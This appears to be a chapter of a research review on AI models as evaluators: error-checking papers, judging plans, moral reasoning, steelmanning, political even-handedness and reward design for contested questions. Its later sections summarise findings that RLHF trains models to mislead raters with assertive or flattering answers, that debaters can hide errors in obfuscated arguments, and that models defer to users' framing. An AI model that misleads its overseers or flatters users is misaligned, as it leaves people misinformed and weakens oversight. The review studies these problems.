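In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers from three leading AI venues, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. One call to the model listed possible mistakes, and another removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that could affect a paper's results or mislead readers. The checker found at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. For example, one paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of items when it had about 0.3 million.

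The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2 percent. Precision was this high largely because small mistakes are common. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, which is about 27 percent of all flags. That share is probably higher than it would be in ordinary papers, because they had picked the 60 from papers in which the checker reported a substantive mistake. They were also evaluating their own tool. When they planted 90 errors in five papers they had co-written, the checker found 60 percent.

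This audit casts doubt on o3's precision of 6.1 percent in SPOT. Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match a listed error as a false alarm, because they thought a model was very unlikely to find a real error they had not listed. But if papers in other fields contain as many small mistakes as AI papers do, some of o3's roughly 300 unmatched flags were probably right. Both figures are compatible with a tool that finds many small mistakes and few that would force a retraction.

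The audit produced about 11,650 flags in total, of which the researchers checked fewer than 3 percent. Google's pilots show more of what happens when flags reach someone who can act on them. Before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, authors could have the Paper Assistant Tool review their papers, and it reviewed more than 4,700. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, reported that it found a fatal bug in his algorithm, which he fixed in time. These are some of the answers that authors gave in a survey:

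| Author's answer | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| It found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |

The review also led 31 percent of the ICML authors to run new experiments. The survey received less than one response for every five papers, and people who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Even so, more than a third of respondents did not describe the feedback as mostly factual, though nearly all wanted to use the tool again. Authors can tolerate false alarms because they know their own paper well enough to dismiss a bad flag in a minute, while someone auditing a stranger's analysis might need a day.

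### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

A flaw in a plan is easier to fix than one in a finished study, but a reviewer of plans has no results to check. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SoundnessBench* whether models can tell sound plans from flawed ones. They took papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental design, leaving out the results. They kept 1,099 proposals whose soundness the conference's reviewers had largely agreed on, 641 rated high and 458 rated low. They then asked twelve models to tell the two groups apart.

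With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0 percent of the flawed proposals on average. A harsh prompt told them to rate a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified. The table gives the average and the results for four of the models.

| | Flawed rejected, ordinary prompt (%) | Sound approved, ordinary prompt (%) | Flawed rejected, harsh prompt (%) | Sound approved, harsh prompt (%) |
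|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0 | 99.4 | 39.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 | 98.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 36.2 |

On average, the harsh prompt made the models stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart. A model that guessed would average 50 percent across the two kinds, however strict it was. The twelve models averaged 58.9 percent with the ordinary prompt and 58.2 percent with the harsh one, but individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62.7 to 69.3 percent, so its verdicts with the ordinary prompt apparently understated how well it could detect flaws. GPT-5.4 was the best model with the ordinary prompt, at 69.6 percent, but with the harsh prompt it rejected every proposal, which gives a score of 50 percent. Anyone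 who builds something like the "honest friend", which relies on a harsh prompt, would need to test the prompt again on each new model.

With the ordinary prompt, a model's approval was only weak evidence that a proposal was sound. About 58 percent of all the proposals were sound, compared with about 63 percent of those the average model approved. The harsh prompt raised the second figure to about 72 percent, but it also led the average model to reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals.

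Some of the approvals counted as mistakes may have been correct, because the conference's reviewers scored whole papers, and a good plan can get a low score if it is carried out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals these researchers considered flawed. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the exact figure is uncertain, but labeling errors can't explain leniency this large.

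### Choosing the better of two proposals

A sound plan may still not be worth carrying out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They started with 93 human-written proposals and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

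Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Across all judgments, agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 49 percent after, where chance is 50. Among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, it rose from 59 to 68 percent, though the second figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Discussion seems to have done more to help people recognize which of their judgments deserved confidence than to bring them into agreement.

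The benchmark uses only confident judgments, made after discussion, in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points. No proposal appears more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs that a single other researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83 percent. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60 percent of the time.

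With so few pairs, luck matters a good deal. A model that guesses is right about each pair with probability 0.5, so over 92 pairs the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. Guessing would give a score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, so Fable 5 is at the edge of what luck could produce. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60 percent is roughly 40 percent. The 92 pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, which makes luck matter more still.

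Fable 5's other results make luck a less likely explanation. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. It scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, more than three standard deviations above chance. Its overall score of 60 percent therefore implies only about 23 percent on the 18 pairs written for the same question. On these pairs, the models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric prohibited this. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. So part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers comes from applying the wrong standard, which developers could probably correct.

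The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models had no discussion. Still, no model came close to 77 percent. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that August, scored near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models also scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A below-chance score is consistent with guessing unless it is under about 40 percent, but these results show no sign that each new generation of models judges proposals better than the last.

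Models do far better at research when they can check by experiment whether they were right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the results to design the next one. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times as high as the best human attempts, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37.

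Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. The split may not be as simple as being good at method and bad at judging importance, since the models tested in *SoundnessBench* approved most of the plans with flawed methods. But those models were older than Opus 5.5, and designing a good study is a different task from finding flaws in someone else's.

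### Weighing evidence on a disputed fact

The last of the three tasks is to judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The models that read the papers on microbes and cancer rated the strength of the evidence much as experts did, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were slightly more lenient and GPT-5 slightly stricter. When listing a study's limitations, however, the models tended to repeat one another while the experts mostly raised complementary points, so asking five models for limitations is a poor substitute for asking five experts.

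Those experts had no strong stake in the answers, but the people studied in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) did. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had skeptical ones. They judged claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone who firmly believes in masks might get wrong.

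Each participant first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In 448 sessions, they then watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds, and could question either one. In another 448, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. All the copies had real sources to cite.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For skeptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate also left people with more sensible levels of confidence. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Lower scores are better, and answering every question with 50 percent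 confidence would score 0.25, so people who heard one adviser did worse than that.

The average for the single adviser combines two large and opposite effects.

| First answer | The adviser argued for | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The truth | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The falsehood | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The truth | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The falsehood | 90 | 18.9% |

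These rows show that an adviser arguing for the truth raised accuracy from about 62 to 84 percent, and one arguing for a falsehood lowered it from about 61 to 37 percent. Half of the people who were initially right changed their minds after an adviser argued for the wrong answer. This was a small version of Finnveden's proposed experiment with misleading AIs, and the participants did not reliably notice when they were being misled. GPT-4o was also weaker than the models people now consult.

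Whether debate helps people more than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser argues for the truth. If that probability is p, and people respond to a more reliable adviser in the same way, their expected accuracy is 37 + 47p percent. This exceeds the 70 percent achieved with debate once p is above about 0.7, so an honest adviser who is right nine times in ten would help these people more than a debate in which one side is always wrong. Debate reduces the risk of being misled for people who don't know how reliable the adviser is, or who suspect it of favoring one side.

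Nobody can calculate p for questions that experts still dispute. Rahman and colleagues could score their participants because experts had already settled the claims, though the public still disagreed about them. When experts are divided, as they might be over the long-run effects of preschool, a debate can still present both cases to a reader, but no one can measure whether it moved the reader toward the truth until better evidence comes in.

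## Moral questions and stating the other side's best case

Better evidence will not settle the preschool argument's premise about a government's duty to poor children, but people who disagree about that premise can still agree on some features of good moral reasoning. An evaluator should identify the facts that matter, such as whether parents can pay. It should correctly work out what follows from a stated principle, even if the principle is mistaken. It should consider the main objections, and its verdict should not depend on details that make no moral difference, such as which option comes first in the question.

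None of this requires deciding which moral theory is true, though judging which details are irrelevant comes close to requiring it. Some people think the children's citizenship is irrelevant and others think it is decisive, so a fair test can only vary details that nobody thinks matter.

### Popular verdicts and ready-made dilemmas

Most tests of moral reasoning in language models measure something simpler than reasoning, which is whether a model's verdicts match a reference answer, such as the judgments of crowd workers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations and found that 52 made this comparison. Only ten asked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a particular answer.

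In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) use an analogy to explain the problem with testing a model's moral judgment against popular verdicts. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Popular verdicts still have some use, since a model that judged cruelty for fun acceptable would clearly have a problem. But on a contested question, the majority verdict shows only which view more people hold.

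Nearly all of the 69 evaluations also used short stories in which someone had already picked out the morally important facts, so the models didn't have to find them. By Snoswell and colleagues' count, only one evaluation gave models raw information to sort through.

Kilov and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 a dozen published dilemmas and asked them to identify the relevant features, assign them weights, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and say what further information they needed. Members of the public then compared the models' answers and human answers in pairs. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's were rated better on four.

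The researchers then repeated the experiment with a dozen unpublished stories, rewritten to remove morally loaded language. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than ordinary people at noticing what mattered. Claude's estimated chance of beating the human answer on this task fell from about 53 percent to about 41 percent. GPT-4o and o1 did about as well as people.

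The models could have seen the published dilemmas in training, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers. Professional philosophers did no better than other people on the new stories, so either their training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas or the public doesn't recognize the skill.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a model's values resemble people's from whether it can apply a moral principle and justify the result. Evaluations often confuse the two.

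*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. The test mostly measures values. Respondents read a dilemma and rank a list of considerations by importance, and they score higher if they favor general moral principles over self-interest or social convention. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, while GPT-4 had scored about 56 and 49. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) had found GPT-4's reasoning on the test comparable to that of typical graduate students.

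R1's lower score may not be a failure of reasoning. The model put professional duty and responsibility to society above kindness and autonomy, and someone who shares those priorities would see no mistake. The effect of language is more worrying, because translating a dilemma should not change which considerations matter. Both models scored about six points lower in Chinese, so this weakness is not unique to R1.

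To test the second ability, Kierans and colleagues took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Roughly, these theories judge acts by their results, by duties and by the character they express. The researchers gave a model either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and asked it to supply the other. One conclusion, for example, was that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. One of its premises was that it is not irrational to refuse a machine that would give you maximum pleasure but cut you off from reality.

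Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's claims that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure penalizes long lists of conclusions. If a model lists four conclusions and only one is correct, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Models often produced such lists. They also split a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two, and the judge model then sometimes gave no credit for either half.

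Changing the instructions helped a good deal. When the researchers told models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Five newer models scored 0.65 to 0.68 with the instructions that worked best for each, but choosing the instructions after seeing the results inflates the scores. When all the models received the same improved instructions, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58.

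Removing the encyclopedia passage and leaving only the premises barely lowered the models' scores, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's considerably. The models apparently already knew these famous arguments, so the test partly measures memory. The reference answers also came from a single model, and no people took the test for comparison. The scores near 0.5 are therefore poor evidence that models can't follow a moral argument, and the higher scores are poor evidence that they could apply a theory to a new case.

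### Moral rubrics and mathematical ability

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that covers more of the reasoning. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote rubrics for its 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in total. Each criterion is something that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, weighted by importance. A judge model checks which criteria a response meets.

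The rubrics don't seem to favor one verdict over another. When experts wrote good essays for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A good response can therefore score well below the maximum.

On average, the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 percent of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives the latter as 41.5 percent, but the 14 scores average 47.9.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor might think less independently and so play worse in tournaments.

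In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the rubrics underrate the models. Lazar also co-wrote the two more skeptical papers above. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write their own rubrics, the models' rubrics covered 84 to 89 percent of what the human rubrics contained. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the human criteria were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own rules. After two AI models rewrote those criteria to be more general, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

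More general criteria are easier to meet, however, so some increase was inevitable. The revised test hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Small models also wrote rubrics that covered over 80 percent of the human ones. Basic moral analysis may be easy for any modern model, or a long list of sensible points may satisfy most rubrics.

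Chiu and colleagues found no clear relation between *MoReBench* scores and scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The *MoReBench* scores also came from chains of thought, which companies such as OpenAI release only as summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains of thought scored near the bottom, but the model came first of 13 when Zhu and Lazar scored the open-ended answers instead.

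Other results also give no sign that models better at mathematics are better at moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues' raters did not clearly prefer o1 to GPT-4o, and R1 came last of the twelve models in the first version of the encyclopedia test. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on mathematics, but they make it unlikely that such training brings large and dependable gains on moral questions, at least as these tests measure them.

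### Training a model to apply a moral theory

Reinforcement learning can more directly improve one kind of moral reasoning, which is deciding dilemmas according to a particular moral theory. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to do this. They started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and recorded which action each would choose.

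In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. According to Claude, a utilitarian would kill him and followers of the other two theories would refuse. An and Du trained the model on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and tested it on 50 others. The model earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted its assigned theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could earn up to 2 more for using words typical of the theory.

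The test prompts did not mention any theory. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, perhaps because the model already leaned that way, with a score of 0.586.

These scores are not percentages of correct decisions. If s is the share of a theory's recommended actions that the model chose, the theory's score is

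e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories)

where τ is a number that controls how much the formula magnifies differences. With τ at 0.1, for example, shares of 70, 30 and 30 percent would give the first theory a score of 0.965. An and Du also reported the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look better than they would on fresh ones. The change toward utilitarianism is still large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

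The training was possible because people who reject a theory can still work out what it recommends, much as they can for the decision theories in DTBench. But they may not always agree on the answer. A utilitarian might spare the wounded soldier because killing prisoners and the wounded makes wars crueler in the long run. The model learned Claude's reading of utilitarianism, so other utilitarians might mark some of its answers wrong.

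The rewards do not, however, indicate which theory is better. The same procedure pushed one copy of the model toward utilitarianism and another toward deontology, and it rewarded each copy for verdicts that would have lowered the other's reward. To reward a model for choosing the right theory, a developer would first have to know which one is right.

### Keeping a verdict stable

Flip tests, which repeat a question with an irrelevant detail changed, can show whether a moral verdict is stable. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

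Wording can have a similar effect. Calling a tax the "estate tax" or the "death tax" should not change anyone's view of it. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), changing only the contested terminology reversed the side that open-weight models supported in 16.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 4.2 percent for three closed models. Models also moved toward the user's politics when a biography described the user as liberal or conservative.

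De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that training can make a model more stable but may not improve its judgment. They trained a small model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments that the model itself rated highest. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3 percent of difficult cases before training and 6.6 percent afterward.

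The model gave in to users about as often as before. When people described a conflict from opposite sides, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before. It also accepted users' framing slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. Its answers became more decisive and used "must" and "should" more often. A user who tests a model only by swapping the order of the options could easily mistake this change for better judgment.

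Resisting the user isn't always an improvement either. Pradhan (2026) tested six models on contested questions in *Advising or Convincing?*. On public policy, three adopted and strengthened the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to give a verdict. Of the responses that argued against the user's stated position, 85 percent never mentioned that the model had its own position. A user who gets such a response can't easily tell whether the objections are the best available or only the ones that support the model's view.

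### Would the other side accept it?

One way around this problem is to ask the model for the best case on each side instead of a verdict. To steelman a position well, a model must find reasons it may not accept and state them without weakening them. People who hold the position are the obvious judges. In an Ideological Turing Test, a statement passes if they recognize it as their own view and would support it. A stricter version could ask supporters to tell the model's statements apart from ones written by other supporters.

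Such a test doesn't require agreement about who is right. But as with the crux finder's summaries, supporters may accept a statement that leaves out the best argument for their view. A model might pass by repeating familiar slogans, or fail because it offered a better argument that supporters had never considered. Philosophers who know the position well could judge the argument's strength separately.

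In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the arguments models give with those people make. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and had five leading models answer the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without a neurotic pursuit of sterility. One human writer argued that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

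Even when the researchers asked for essays as different as possible, a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98.1 percent of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8 percent of those made by only one. Part of this gap is expected because the newspaper had invited its writers and probably wanted variety. Unusual arguments are also not always strong.

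The result is more relevant to steelmanning when the position is already fixed. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the humans' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. Giving a model the writer's main argument, background and tone only partly closed the gap. The models tended to give general, hedged reasons, while people gave concrete ones. A model asked to argue against preschool subsidies might therefore write a reasonable essay about costs and parental choice but leave out the reason a particular opponent cares about most.

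### Paired requests from opposite sides

Recruiting supporters of hundreds of positions would be expensive, so developers mostly use a cheaper test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) names the Ideological Turing Test as an aim for the company's models, but its test measures whether a model treats opposite requests alike. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

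Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent and Sonnet 4.5 94 percent. Anthropic treats these four scores as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. Extended thinking did not significantly improve the Claude models' results, so longer reasoning seems to add little here.

The grades depend partly on what a grader counts as engagement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders still agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But two equally weak essays would count as even-handed, so a high score doesn't show that either side got its best case.

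Other groups found more bias in later tests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They used one judge prompt to compare the two answers for differences in framing, such as caveats on one side only, and another to rate how helpful each answer was. They also ran Anthropic's test.

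| Model | Similar framing (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Anthropic's test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |

GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity. When asked to attack Islam, it declined, offered a critique of particular laws and movements, and stressed that Muslims are diverse. A reader who saw only one answer could not have detected the difference in treatment.

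Some differences between paired answers are legitimate, though. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so accurate criticisms of them will differ. The training behind the last row rewarded answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning text, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint of an issue is not necessarily the consensus view. The midpoint may also be false on a question of fact.

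Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models in 16 languages. Their judge model rated 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs as uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most failures. All 11 models leaned the same way on these topics, so switching to another company's model would not remove the bias. The overall rate is uncertain, because the most lenient of three judge models passed 97.2 percent of the pairs, but the judges agreed about which topics were worst.

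### When a steelman misleads

Anthropic argues that a model which makes a better case for one side fails to respect users' independence and to help them form their own judgments. Someone who has met only a poor version of an opposing view may also reject it for a reason its supporters answered long ago. A good steelman shows them what they would have to refute. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 suggest that hearing both sides can also make people more accurate.

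A fluent model can write an impressive case for almost anything. Readers often take a well-organized argument as a sign that there is a lot to be said for a position, but such arguments are worthless as a sign if every position has one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a judge model compared arguments that four models wrote for and against their own prior beliefs. It tended to rate the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. This shows that a model can make a polished case for a view it would otherwise reject. It doesn't prove that weak positions got the better arguments, because the models' prior beliefs may have been wrong.

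This danger is greatest on questions of fact, where one side may be wrong and equally good essays for both sides suggest a doubt that the evidence does not support. On a moral question, there is less reason to fear that a steelman makes a position look stronger than it is, because nobody has an agreed way to show that the position is weak overall. The factual premises need checking in both cases. An honest writer making the best case against preschool subsidies can argue that primary schools would make better use of the money, but can't invent a study to prove it.

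Caveats inside a steelman would protect readers but weaken the case they asked to see. A model can avoid this conflict by first presenting the position in terms its supporters accept, then separately identifying which premises the evidence contradicts and which ones people reject because their values differ.

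## Training a judge where there is no answer key

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer a model writes. In mathematics, a program can score answers, but no program can check whether a steelman is fair or whether an objection to preschool subsidies is good. To train a model on such tasks, a developer needs a judge that can score hundreds of thousands of arguments. The judge can imitate human ratings, apply a written rubric, or pick the winner of a debate between models.

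### Imitating human ratings

Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give that answer the higher score. The reward model then scores new answers from a second model during that model's training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how it is scored by a reward model that predicts this approval. Training directly raises only the score. Correctness, which the developer wants, may not rise with it, because people overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns these tendencies and adds mistakes of its own, especially on answers unlike those people rated. Training tends to produce such answers because it keeps changing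 the language model in whatever way raises the score.

On contested questions, the raters' opinions also affect the scores. If most of them believe that governments have a duty to poor children, the reward model may learn to give low scores to even good objections to that duty.

### Applying a rubric

A rubric makes the standard explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is

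r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An answer key is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer matches the key. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Here is an invented rubric for objections to the preschool argument:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
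| Names a claim the argument depends on | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gives a good reason to doubt that claim | 0.7 | No |
| Includes a concrete example | 0.3 | Yes |
| Does not misrepresent the author | 0.9 | Yes |

This objection scores 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76, without giving any good reason to doubt the argument. The rubric would be better if it weighted the second criterion more heavily, but someone has to notice the problem before they can correct it.

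Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In their best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
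| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics clearly helped, but about a third of the largest gain depended on having a reference answer. On a contested question, people would disagree about which answer to use as the reference. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. Rubrics also improved scores on GPQA Diamond, by up to 7 percent relative to training on bare ratings. That test has an answer key, so the judge's biases can't explain the improvement.

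Rubrics can also catch errors that answer keys miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious steps even when the final answer is right. Such rubrics would catch a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important.

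### Letting models argue with each other

In self-play, a model improves by competing against copies of itself. This worked for Go because the rules decide who has won. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose a substitute for such rules, ArgRank, which scores the parties to a debate. ArgRank draws on coherentism, the view that beliefs gain support by fitting together, and on methods for finding the most authoritative points in a network. The researchers trained a model, DebateGPT, to earn high ArgRank scores in debates with itself, using mostly model-generated text.

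Such a reward does not require people to rate individual arguments, but a model could earn it with a coherent set of false claims, and could pass a consistency test the same way.

The other approach is to let a judge decide who won the debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when an opponent has a reason to point it out. But a debater may make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't find a mistake they know it contains. AI safety researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Cooper and colleagues think it is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included a clarity score in their rubric partly because of it.

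Debates about COVID-19 made people's judgments more accurate, but the debaters were ordinary copies of GPT-4o that had not been trained to win. Such training might make a model better at exposing its opponent's errors, at hiding its own, or both. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues removed the outside judge and rewarded a model for the arguments it rated highest itself. The model became more decisive but did not give in to users any less often.

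### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a first step toward a reward model for contested arguments. The researchers trained the open model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict expert ratings from LMCA, the dataset of objections to mostly philosophical and political positions.

The model reads a position, an objection and the rubric, and must answer at once with a digit from 0 to 9. The model assigns each digit a probability, and the rating is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the model gives 20 percent to 6, 50 percent to 7 and 30 percent to 8, the rating is 7.1.

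A rating produced this way is the same every time, whereas a model that reasons first may reach a different rating on each attempt. It also takes little compute, which matters because a training run that scores 512 answers per round, as DeepSeek's did, needs 512,000 ratings in 1,000 rounds. The experts had written down few of their reasons, so the researchers had ratings to train on but hardly any examples of good reasoning. The untrained Qwen is also only slightly less accurate when it skips the reasoning.

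The training target is a spread of probabilities centered on the expert's rating. The standard form of such a target, a discrete Gaussian, gives digit k the probability

q(k) = exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−(j − μ)² / 2σ²)

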